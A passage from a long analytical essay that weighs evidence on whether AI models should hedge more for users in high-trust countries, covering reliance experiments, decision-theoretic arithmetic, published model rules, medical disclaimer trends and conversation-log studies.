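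When Ma and colleagues added AI advice, better-calibrated self-confidence led people to reject fewer right suggestions and improved their results, but it didn't lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions. This makes sense, because a person who has just thought of reasons to doubt her own answer is more likely to take someone else's. A developer who wants the user in Mumbai to be more careful would have to ask her to doubt the assistant's answer, and a general "are you sure?" might not do that.

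### Responding to each user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason tested a version of the proposal on individuals, using an AI that changed its behaviour as each user's trust rose and fell.

Each session had 30 questions. Some participants were members of the public who answered school science questions with two options, and others were doctors who diagnosed invented patients from lists of four conditions. On each question, the participant answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time in two versions of the experiment and 64% in the third, where it was also overconfident.

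The researchers looked at questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Trust after one question strongly predicted what people did on the next. Across the three versions, the correlation of trust with switching to the AI's answer ranged from .80 to .95, with overreliance from .50 to .78, and with underreliance from −.74 to −.90. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

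The correlations look stronger than the relationship is, because the researchers grouped all decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. This is still better evidence than Shaw and Nave's that trust affects reliance, because people rated their trust before deciding.

#### Counter-arguments and supporting arguments

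When a participant's trust was 9 or 10, the AI added one or two reasons why its suggestion might be wrong. If it suggested acute laryngitis for a hoarse child, for example, it might add that the location of the pain could also point to tonsillitis. GPT-4o wrote these counter-arguments in advance. At moments of high trust, they reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. They also reduced the sum of overreliance and underreliance by 19–36%, so participants weren't simply rejecting every suggestion.

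When trust was 4 or lower, the AI instead gave reasons in favour of its suggestion, which cut underreliance by 13–31%. In a further experiment, an AI that used both methods did better than one that used either alone.

When other groups saw the same explanations on every question, the benefits shrank or disappeared. Constant counter-arguments helped less than well-timed ones. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw counter-arguments did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Constant supporting arguments made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

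A country-level setting that added caveats to every answer in India would resemble the constant version more than the well-timed one. A user there would see the caveats both when she trusted the assistant completely and when it had just misled her and she was already suspicious.

#### Pauses

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried delays without any new information. When trust was high, participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the suggestion before they could decide, which reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, showing them a message for ten seconds that falsely said the AI was thinking didn't help.

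People who saw supporting arguments had to wait 15 seconds before answering, to encourage them to read. If people who saw counter-arguments also had to wait, the delay may explain some of the counter-arguments' effect, since a plain pause worked too. A developer might then get part of the benefit from a short delay, without having the assistant express doubt. Few people would accept a ten-second delay before every recipe, though it is tolerable before a drug dose.

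#### A test with a real language model

The last experiment replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. Thirty people used it without adaptation, and another thirty used a version that adapted to their trust.

| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
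| Accuracy when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements for such a simple change, but adapting to users' trust may not explain all of them. The model answered each question ten times, and its most common answer became the suggestion. When trust was high, users saw a counter-argument only if at least one of the ten attempts had reached the other answer. The counter-arguments therefore warned users only about questions on which the model's answers varied, and such selective warnings might have helped at any level of trust. The experiment had no group that saw the same warnings regardless of trust, so it can't separate the two explanations.

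#### Detecting trust

All of this depended on people reporting how much they trusted the AI after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction alone, using information such as how often the AI had recently been right. They scored how well each method detected high trust and low trust by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct. No method scored above 0.5 for either. For example, a method would score 0.5 if it missed half the cases and half of its detections were wrong.

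This would be even harder for a real assistant, because the estimates used the correct answer to each question, which an assistant usually doesn't have. It could instead ask users to rate their trust. Asking made little difference to people's behavior in the experiment, but users would soon get annoyed if they were asked after every message.

The failure is awkward for individual adaptation, but a national average is an even poorer guide to one person's trust at a given moment.

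The experiments were also small, with 30 members of the public or 20 doctors in each group. When the researchers recalculated the results person by person, most comparisons at high or low trust included fewer than ten people. Counter-arguments could also change who reached a trust rating of 9 or 10, so the groups may not have been fully comparable at those ratings. All participants were from the United Kingdom or the United States, where average trust in AI is fairly low. People whose high trust comes from something other than the AI's last few answers, such as their government's support for AI, might respond differently.

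### Health workers in Rajasthan

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) is the closest test of an intervention designed for one population. The participants were 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, all local women who advise families on matters such as vaccination and childbirth. They had been in the job for 15 years on average, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model before.

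The researchers showed the health workers pictures of chatbot conversations in Hindi and asked whether they would follow the advice. Half of the advice was wrong. If a family resisted a hospital birth, for instance, the right advice was to keep counselling the family and the wrong advice was to stop. The chatbot could present the same advice neutrally, as what most health workers in the area do, as the experience of a fellow health worker, or as a guideline from the health department.

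The table combines the routine questions with harder ones in which official guidance clashed with local realities. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Advice presented as | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 18 of 33 (55%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| What most local health workers do | 20 of 29 (69%) | 23 of 29 (79%) |
| A fellow health worker's experience | 34 of 36 (94%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
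| A health department guideline | 2 of 25 (8%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |

The official style nearly eliminated overreliance without clearly increasing underreliance. No hedge in the other experiments came close to that result. The official style expressed no doubt and, if anything, sounded more authoritative than the other styles.

In interviews, the women said the formal tone made them stop and compare the advice with their training. One said she already knew the right answer, but "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". A story from a colleague felt like confirmation, so they agreed quickly. When they weren't sure of the answer, they treated the colleague's experience as evidence.

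If this explanation is right, the official style worked because people knew the official guidelines and could notice when a message misquoted them. It may not work on the user with a fever in Mumbai, who has probably never read a guideline on paracetamol. She might take a wrong answer more seriously if it seemed to come from the health department.

The women also disliked the official style, which protected them best. When they chose between two chatbots, the one that told colleagues' stories won 53 of its 61 comparisons, while the official one won 11. A company that designed its assistant around what users in Rajasthan liked would have picked the storytelling version, which was the most dangerous.

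Wadhwa and colleagues worry more about overreliance than underreliance, because a health worker who rejects good advice still has her training and supervisors. This is reasonable for trained staff but less convincing for a patient who would otherwise have to guess.

The samples were small, and several of the answers came from the same women. They were also responding to pictures rather than holding a conversation, and no real patient depended on their choice. But the difference between 8% and 94% is too big to put down to chance, and it occurred within a single population. The women's general level of trust in AI didn't determine how much wrong advice they would accept, so a developer who looked only at India's average trust score would miss most of what affected their decisions.

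The study had no comparison group in another country, so it can't show that Indian health workers need a different design from, say, Norwegian ones. It does show that developers should test designs with the people who will use them, and that options besides expressing more doubt are worth testing.

### Whether the effects last

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. But an assistant's users may see the same hedge thousands of times, and people tend to stop noticing what they see constantly. Japanese readers tend to discount hedges, which are common in their language, and this may be an example.

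The same problem may have affected the groups in *Adjust for Trust* that saw counter-arguments on all 30 questions. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examined the counter-arguments less closely because they were always there. The counter-arguments may instead have done harm from the start, by giving people bad reasons to reject good suggestions. Comparing the first ten questions with the last ten would help distinguish these explanations.

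Wadhwa and colleagues are similarly unsure how the effect of their official style would change over time. The style worked because it was unusual enough to make people pause, so the effect could fade as the style became routine. It could also grow stronger if the advice kept proving to match the guidelines.

It would matter less that people stopped noticing prompts if the prompts had taught them to check for themselves. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants judged real photographs with misleading captions. One group used a fact-checking chatbot that asked them questions about the picture, the caption and the source before giving its verdict. Other groups got links, a written explanation or no help.

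The chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later, without the chatbot, that advantage was gone. The group that had used it had slipped by 0.1 points on a five-point scale relative to the group that had received no help, although that decline could be due to chance. In India the decline also appeared on claims the chatbot had never discussed, so people there had not learned a method they could apply to new cases.

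Jaidka and colleagues also describe a smaller experiment in which 67 people spent a month checking news with an AI. Their accuracy rose while they had its help, but four weeks after losing it they were less accurate than at the start.

Both experiments were about using AI to judge other people's claims, and learning to check an assistant's own answers might be easier. Still, the results give little reason to hope that a few weeks of prompts would make users permanently more careful. Jaidka and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three countries in how the benefit faded, but their national samples were too small to rule one out.

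## What a country-level setting could achieve in theory

None of these experiments tested a country-level setting. Based on simple arithmetic, such a setting could probably achieve little unless the assistant is less accurate than its users or following its mistakes does far more harm than rejecting its good advice.

### When lower trust means fewer errors

Trust matters most when the user and the assistant disagree. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, so that one side is right in every disagreement, and let *a* be the share of disagreements in which the assistant is right. Lowering trust then reduces errors only if:

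(1 − *a*) × fall in overreliance > *a* × rise in underreliance

The left side is the errors users avoid by accepting fewer wrong answers, and the right side is the errors they add by rejecting more correct ones.

*Adjust for Trust* reports realistic figures for doctors. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, a fall of 18 points. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise, a rise of 28 points. With these figures, moving doctors from high to low trust reduces errors only if *a*, the share of disagreements in which the assistant is right, is below 18 / (18 + 28), or about 0.39. If the assistant were right in 60 of 100 disagreements, the change would prevent about seven errors and cause about 17.

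The 0.39 is only a rough guide, because the two differences come from different comparisons. The 8% includes doctors with both middling and low trust, and the 40% includes doctors with high trust. Both differences are also correlations. A doctor may have trusted the assistant because it had just been right several times, and a hedge that lowered her trust might not change her decisions by the same amount.

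The doctors also chose between four diagnoses, so when a doctor and the simulated assistant disagreed, both could be wrong. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, and the assistant was right 71% of the time. The researchers picked the assistant's mistakes at random, so both were wrong in about 11% of disagreements. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't help if the doctor's own is also wrong, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.34. By the same calculation, the assistant was right in about 41% of disagreements, which is above that point. These doctors would therefore have made a few more errors at low trust than at high trust, even though the assistant was slightly less accurate than they were.

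Some errors do more harm than others. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an assistant to clinicians may worry more about overreliance because it could be held liable. If accepting a wrong answer does *r* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the left side of the inequality is multiplied by *r*. The table shows how large *r* must be for lowering trust to do more good than harm. It uses the doctors' 18 and 28 points and assumes that each question has two possible answers, that the user is right 70% of the time unaided, and that the user and the assistant don't tend to get the same questions wrong.

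| Assistant's accuracy | Disagreements in which it is right | Lower trust pays if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 63% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 79% | 6.0 |
| 95% | 89% | 12.7 |

When all errors are equally harmful, lowering trust helps only if the assistant is clearly worse than the user. If the assistant is 95% accurate, lowering trust helps only if following a wrong answer is at least about 13 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for a dangerous drug combination, where following a wrong answer could be fatal and rejecting a right one means a walk to the pharmacy, but it is hard to believe for a recipe. This is a good argument for more caution on dangerous questions, but it applies equally in high-trust and low-trust countries.

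As assistants improve, a warier user has fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to reject. The assumption about mistakes could be wrong, though. Lower trust helps even less if a better assistant's remaining mistakes are ones its users would make too, and it helps more if they are about things the users know well, such as the local events on which models did badly in Marathi.

### Stronger and weaker assistants

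*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier experiment to compare a strong assistant, GPT-4o, with a weak one, a small Llama model. Online workers answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of the two assistants. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that always picked the answer more likely to be right followed it about 92% of the time and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, so more trust would have helped. More trust would not have helped with Llama. The same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, apparently because the workers could judge the model's reasoning, which the rule didn't take into account.

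Trusting an assistant too little can sometimes protect people. If a user and an assistant both rely on the same newspaper article, and she treats its answer as independent confirmation, she counts the article twice. In Kong and colleagues' model, a weak assistant can make such a user less accurate than she would be alone if she already has more than 1 − *β*/2 of the assistant's evidence, where *β* is the weight she gives its advice and 1 means no discount. That threshold is half of the evidence if she gives the advice full weight and rises to three quarters if she gives it half weight.

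The overlap in the data was far smaller than that, at roughly 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Even in maths, where it was highest, it reached only about 20%. The workers also gave the AI just over a quarter of the weight that an ideal user would have given it. This exception doesn't seem to have mattered here, though it may matter for experts who consult an assistant trained on their own textbooks.

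In another experiment, people became more accurate just by agreeing with the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while another also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The second group followed right advice more often (77% against 68%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35% against 44%). Its accuracy was five percentage points higher, although it was no better at telling good advice from bad.

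People would lose those five points if a hedge had the opposite effect. They would catch about eight more of every 100 wrong answers but also reject about ten more of every 100 right ones, and right answers were three times as common.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

Even a user with well-calibrated trust will sometimes follow a wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) therefore proposes judging users by whether they followed whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment, regardless of the outcome.

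Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare that with how often an ideal user would, given the same information. They divide the person's lost accuracy into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. To separate the two, they calculate the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

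Suppose an assistant is right in 60 of 100 disagreements. An ideal user follows it 60 times and ends up with 80 right answers. A real user follows it 70 times and ends up with 66, though the best possible score for someone who follows it that often is 78. She gets 14 fewer right answers than the ideal user, two because she follows the assistant too often and 12 because she follows it on the wrong questions.

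By this standard she relies on the assistant too much, but a hedge on every answer would probably make her worse off. Of the 70 answers she followed, 48 were right. If the hedge made her reject ten of those answers at random, she would lose about seven right answers and avoid about three wrong ones. So a developer can't assume that lowering trust will help, even in a country where people rely on AI more than they should.

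Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had tested several kinds of AI explanation on questions from the American law-school admission test, and suspected that the explanations hadn't helped because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than an ideal user would, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The calculation may overstate how well the ideal user would do, because she has learned from the same data used to score her, but a more conservative version led to the same conclusion.

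### How much nationality reveals about trust

A country-level setting also depends on how well nationality predicts a user's trust in AI. In the Melbourne survey, average trust was 4.4 in Norway and 3.2 in Finland. Suppose individual scores in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, so that about two thirds of people are within 1.5 points of their country's average. A random Norwegian's score would then be higher than a random Finn's by 1.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1, and the Finn would be the more trusting about 29% of the time.

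India and Norway are closer, at 5.2 and 4.4. If a developer picked one user at random from each country, the Norwegian would be more trusting about 35% of the time, but the Indian would still get the extra hedges under a country-level setting.

The 1.5 is a guess, and a bell curve doesn't quite fit a scale that stops at 7. But the guess puts 30% of Finns above the neutral point, which is not far from the 25% the survey classed as willing to trust AI.

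The same assumptions allow a rough comparison of uniform, country-level and individual settings. Suppose a user's ideal amount of caution depends only on her trust, and the harm from a setting grows with the square of its distance from that ideal. The baseline is a single setting for everyone, suited to the average user. The "ten countries" are those in the earlier table of trust scores, with equal numbers of users in each.

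| Setting | Harm from mismatch removed |
|---|---|
| One setting for everyone | 0% (starting point) |
| By country, India and Norway | 7% |
| By country, ten countries | 17% |
| By country, Nigeria and Finland | 33% |
| By individual, with a realistic estimate of trust | 26% |
| By individual, with perfect knowledge of trust | 100% |

The 26% comes from the best of the five methods that Srinivasan and Thomason tried for estimating trust. Its estimates had a correlation of .51 with the trust that users reported, which means they could account for 26% of the variation (.51 squared). This is probably an overestimate, because the method had access to the correct answers. Even so, a mediocre guess about the individual predicts trust better than nationality does, except between countries as far apart in trust as Nigeria and Finland.

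All of these percentages flatter the proposal, because they assume that more trusting users always need more caution, however accurate the assistant is.

Country-level settings achieve so little because people within a country differ much more from each other than country averages do. A single setting halfway between India and Norway is 0.4 points from either average, while a person is typically about 1.5 points from their own country's average. Squared, these distances are 0.16 and 2.25.

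Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found something similar in a fact-checking experiment. They chose the way of sharing an AI's predictions that gave the highest accuracy across people in general, then calculated the benefit of tailoring it to each person's comprehension, effort or accuracy on the first few questions. Tailoring barely improved the predicted accuracy. They explain this with the envelope theorem, which implies that small departures from the best setting make very little difference to the result. They didn't compare nationalities, and larger differences between people could matter more.

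### One default, many defaults, or a choice

The choice between these settings resembles an older problem in law and economics. *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (Sunstein, 2012) compares giving everyone the same default, asking people to choose, and giving each person a default based on what is known about them. Sunstein recommends weighing the burden of making decisions against the harm from getting them wrong. A single default works well when the subject is confusing and people have similar needs. When people's needs differ, personalised defaults are better, provided they are accurate and whoever sets them is trustworthy. But collecting the information needed to personalise them can be expensive and intrusive.

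A country-level setting is a personalised default based on a single fact, the user's country. It is cheap and needs little private information, but it isn't accurate enough to provide much of the benefit Sunstein has in mind.

Letting users switch off the extra hedges would help less than one might hope, because people tend to keep defaults. Sunstein notes that about 12% of Germans consented to donate their organs, compared with 99.9% of Austrians. He attributes the gap to the default rather than culture, since Austria presumed consent and Germany did not. Developers could easily make the mistake of reading the effect of a default as a difference in national attitudes.

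Asking users how cautious they want the assistant to be would avoid guessing, but they might choose badly. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) analyses this tradeoff mathematically. A single mandated option can't match the ideal when the best option varies enough from person to person. Free choice can do better than the mandate, or worse if people misjudge what is good for them. The health workers in Rajasthan, for example, preferred the chatbot style that misled them most often.

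### How extra hedges weaken the useful ones

Even if a developer knew exactly who trusted AI too much, adding hedges could make the existing ones less useful. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers:

| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16 | 64 |
| Wrong | 16 | 4 |

A hedged answer is right half the time, and an unhedged one 94% of the time, so the hedge is a useful warning. If the developer decides that users in Mumbai are too trusting and hedges half of the unhedged answers at random, the hedged group gains 32 right answers and two wrong ones, for a total of 48 right and 18 wrong. A hedged answer is then right 73% of the time, not much less than the 80% for all answers.

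Before the change, a user who checked every answer the assistant hedged would check 32 answers and find 16 mistakes. Now she has to check 66 to find 18, so the extra 34 checks catch only two more mistakes. If she has time for only 32 checks and picks from the hedged answers at random, she will find about nine mistakes instead of 16.

Choosing the extra hedges more carefully would help little. Even if the 34 newly hedged answers included all four mistakes the assistant had not yet hedged, 70% of hedged answers would still be right. The assistant had already hedged most of its mistakes, so nearly all the new hedges would fall on right answers.

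The calculation assumes that users know, or gradually learn, how often hedged answers are right. Until they do, the extra hedges may just make them rely on the assistant less, with the same benefits and drawbacks as in the first model.

Economists call this kind of added noise "garbling". A perfectly rational user can never do better with a garbled signal than with the original, but real people sometimes might. If an AI's confidence makes them stop thinking, hiding some of it could make them try harder.

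Agarwal and colleagues looked for this effect. Their participants judged whether statements were true, usually with an AI's estimate of the probability. Participants put in less effort when they saw the estimates, by about 9% to 11% on measures such as time spent and use of outside sources, but their accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. They also gained more from a mixture of very confident and very doubtful estimates than from middling ones. Under that condition, showing the AI's real confidence is better than showing any garbled version of it.

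That conclusion assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that this is typically false when the person and the AI draw on the same information. In practice the approach worked fairly well, with predictions for five policies all within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

An assistant can express doubt honestly without showing exact percentages. In the same experiment, participants who saw only three possible estimates, corresponding to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", were right 72.5% of the time, about as often as those who saw exact figures. A developer who wanted more caution could likewise keep a strong hedge for the 32 most doubtful answers and add a milder one to the next group. Users everywhere could then see which answers most needed checking.

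## Evidence from assistants in public use

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells its assistant to be more cautious in countries where people trust AI more. Under both companies' published rules, how much doubt the assistant expresses should depend on how sure it is. Records of real use show that people sometimes defer to assistants in harmful ways, but the records don't show whether this happens more often in countries where trust is higher.

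### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants ChatGPT and its other models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model should express uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". It should consider how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. By default, it should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages.

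The two factors OpenAI lists concern the answer and its consequences, not how trusting the user is. A supporter of the proposal might still point to the words "or should", arguing that a trusting user needs the hedge more if they would act on a doubtful answer that a warier user would check. But neither factor gives a model a reason to hedge an answer it is sure of.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and its developer makes it hedge every answer in Mumbai, 90 answers in 100 become worse by this ranking and ten become better. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and OpenAI doesn't put numbers on the ranking.

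Under a separate rule for medical, legal and financial questions, the model should give useful information, add a short disclaimer or suggest professional help where appropriate, and leave definitive advice to professionals. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. A good answer explains the usual cause and when to see a doctor, while a bad one only gives a diagnosis. By this standard, the users in Oslo and Mumbai should both get a useful answer about their painkillers, with a note on when to ask a pharmacist.

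### Room for a country-level setting

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it.

| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the same standards in similar situations | Root | Nobody |
| Add a disclaimer to medical, legal and financial advice | Developer | OpenAI, or the company that builds the app |
| Avoid factual errors, and hedge when confidence is low | User | The above, or the user, by explicit instruction |
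| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Any of the above, and context alone can be enough |

In the last row, OpenAI promises that adapting a model to a country will never override rules above the guideline level in its own consumer products, except to comply with the law. This promise doesn't protect the main rule on expressing uncertainty, which is only a guideline.

A later, stricter statement, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), promises that localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". This rules out the proposal only if hedges count as substance rather than tone. Replacing "I think" with a Hindi phrase that conveys the same doubt changes only the language, but telling one user that two medicines are safe together and another that they may not be seems to change the substance.

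OpenAI also promises to identify any information it adds to localized answers. If an extra warning counts as added information, OpenAI would have to tell the user in Mumbai that she was seeing it because of where she lives. She might reasonably ask why, and the warning might affect her less or annoy her more than one that seemed to be about her question.

The fairness rule in the first row may also conflict with lowering trust only in high-trust societies. OpenAI illustrates the rule with two students, Mike and Maria, who submit the same proof and should get the same score. Two people who ask the same question about the same medicines seem similar, although OpenAI's example is about judging people's work. A supporter could also reply that users' trust in AI is a relevant difference, unlike a student's name when grading a proof.

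OpenAI already lets caveats vary with a user's background. In one of its examples, a user who has said they are in the United States asks whether Black lives matter and then whether all lives matter. The model answers yes to the second question and adds a note on the political history of the phrase. When someone asks in Korean whether all lives matter, with no such background, the model just answers yes. The note depends on whether the context is relevant to the user, not on how readily Americans or Koreans believe chatbots.

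A closer precedent is OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which introduced extra safeguards for users aged 13 to 17 because teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. So OpenAI is willing to make its assistant more cautious with a whole group. But age is a much better basis for this than nationality. Nearly all 13-year-olds are less mature than nearly all adults, whereas on the rough assumptions used earlier, a random Norwegian would trust AI more than a random Indian about a third of the time.

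OpenAI has also begun adapting ChatGPT to particular countries. Its first pilot, a version for students in Estonia, uses local curricula and teaching methods. The company could probably add a national rule on hedging without much technical difficulty.

Other companies that build apps on OpenAI's model could also add a country-level setting. OpenAI encourages them to follow its promises on localization but doesn't require it. For example, an Indian pharmacy chain could instruct its assistant to refer every drug question to a pharmacist. That might be sensible if a pharmacist was on duty in the shop, and it wouldn't depend on any belief about how trusting Indians are.

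These details come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats calibration as part of honesty, which means that Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Expressing extra doubt because users live in a trusting society would break this rule, just as false certainty would.

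Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as having Claude write code that they couldn't write themselves. This test applies to individuals, so national averages are of little use in judging whether someone passes it. A programmer in Lagos who uses Claude all day and is glad of it would pass, while a student in Helsinki who wanted to learn to write but let Claude do his essays might not. Anthropic also considers Claude too cautious when it adds needless caveats.

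OpenAI's rules on reliance, which apply everywhere, are mostly about relationships. Its models should support users' ties to other people and help users make their own decisions. The rules address a different danger from that of a user accepting a wrong answer about ibuprofen.

### Whether assistants follow the rules

Published rules show what a company intends. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of how the company's models behave.

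*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested how well 16 models from six companies followed their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% against an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% against OpenAI's Spec. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on some important rules, including the one on regulated advice, which covers medical questions. The two averages don't show which company's model behaved better, because the rules differ. Both models are also old now, and OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

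OpenAI now publishes its own tests to measure how well models follow its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The company reports broad improvement over time. But the tests cover as many rules as possible with a small number of examples, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model hedges the right amount in Hindi.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Disclaimers have become rare in AI models' answers about medicine, where one might most expect them. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. It searched the answers for disclaimers, meaning reminders that the output is no substitute for professional advice.

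The share of language models' answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Among models that interpret images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. By then, most models gave no disclaimers.

This may overstate how much useful caution disappeared. A search for standard disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" can miss advice such as "see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days", which is probably more helpful. ChatGPT also displays a general reminder to check important facts, separately from the model's answers, but the experiments on warnings suggest that such reminders may do little to stop people from following bad advice.

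The decline matters to the proposal mainly because a developer that wanted more caution in India in 2025 would have been adding disclaimers to an assistant that hardly gave any, in India or anywhere else. If the lack of disclaimers is dangerous in India, it is also dangerous in Norway. Sharma and colleagues recommend disclaimers that fit the clinical context of each answer, which would mean a stronger warning about a suspicious mole than about a cold, whichever country the patient was in.

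Companies have commercial reasons to keep caveats short. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant model in March 2026, it said the new version had fewer unnecessary caveats and that the update reflected user feedback. OpenAI also cut "overly declarative phrasing", so it wasn't simply making the model sound more certain. But if users everywhere complain about caveats, a company that adds more in one country can expect complaints there too.

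ChatGPT users can already choose a style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji in a settings menu. A control for how cautious the answers sound would fit easily into the same menu.

### Deference in real conversations

Company logs show what people ask assistants when nobody has recruited them for a study, which surveys and experiments can't show. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper looked for signs of what it calls disempowerment, in which talking to an assistant leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that aren't really their own.

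Severe cases were rare as a share of conversations. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, or roughly one in 1,300. They also estimate that users showing signs of severe vulnerability would account for about 300,000 conversations a day, or one in 300.

"Potential" means that a conversation could have distorted someone's beliefs, not that it did. The researchers also looked for signs that conversations had actually affected people, and found fewer of these.

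The risk varied widely by subject. Software development made up about 40% of conversations but carried minimal risk. If it carried no risk, the rate of severe potential for distortion in all other conversations would be about one in 800. A chatbot used less for programming might therefore have a higher overall rate than Claude.

If conversations in India were like the sample as a whole, a country-level setting that made an assistant hedge in all of them would add doubt to about 1,300 conversations for every one with severe potential for distortion. About 500 of those would be about software. The assistant can identify a conversation's topic, so it could avoid hedging in conversations about software without any information about national attitudes.

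Hedging may also be the wrong remedy in severe cases. One example in OpenAI's Spec is a user who believes that television newscasters can read his thoughts. If an assistant agrees with him, adding "I may be wrong" does little good. The assistant needs to avoid endorsing the belief and, if he is distressed, encourage him to talk to someone.

The logs offer some support for the idea that deference is dangerous. The researchers looked for warning signs such as "authority projection", in which a user treats Claude as an authority over them. These signs were associated with greater potential for disempowerment, and with more signs that it had happened. The association doesn't show which came first. Also, an automated system judged both from the same conversation, so a dramatic message might have counted towards both.

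The low rates also do not show that ordinary overreliance is rare. A person who accepts a wrong drug dose, thanks the assistant and leaves may show no sign of disempowerment. Researchers often cannot tell from the conversation alone whether the answer was wrong, whether the user checked it elsewhere, or what the user did next. Shaw and Nave planted the wrong answers themselves, so they could count how often people accepted them.

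*Who's in Charge?* breaks its results down by subject, which doesn't help compare countries such as Norway and India. To test the proposal with logs, a company would need to compare conversations from several countries on the same subjects, about questions with known answers. It would also need to know how many of its users in each country were vulnerable or had nobody else to ask.

Data on usage by country provide only weak evidence. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that people in countries with less Claude use per person were more likely than people in heavy-use countries to hand over whole tasks instead of working through them with Claude, even after adjusting for the type of task. India and Nigeria, where trust in AI is high, were among the countries with low use per person.

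This is what one would expect if trusting populations checked less, but people who hand over a task may still check the result. More than half of Indian use was for coding, where a mistake often shows up as soon as someone runs the program. A country's early Claude users may also be unusual, and their habits could change as more people there start using it.

### Four cases

Individual cases can show how relying on AI leads to harm. In Norway, where social trust is among the highest in the world, the municipality of Tromsø produced a report in 2025 to support changes to its schools. Journalists found that some of the research it cited didn't exist, and the municipality admitted that staff had used AI.

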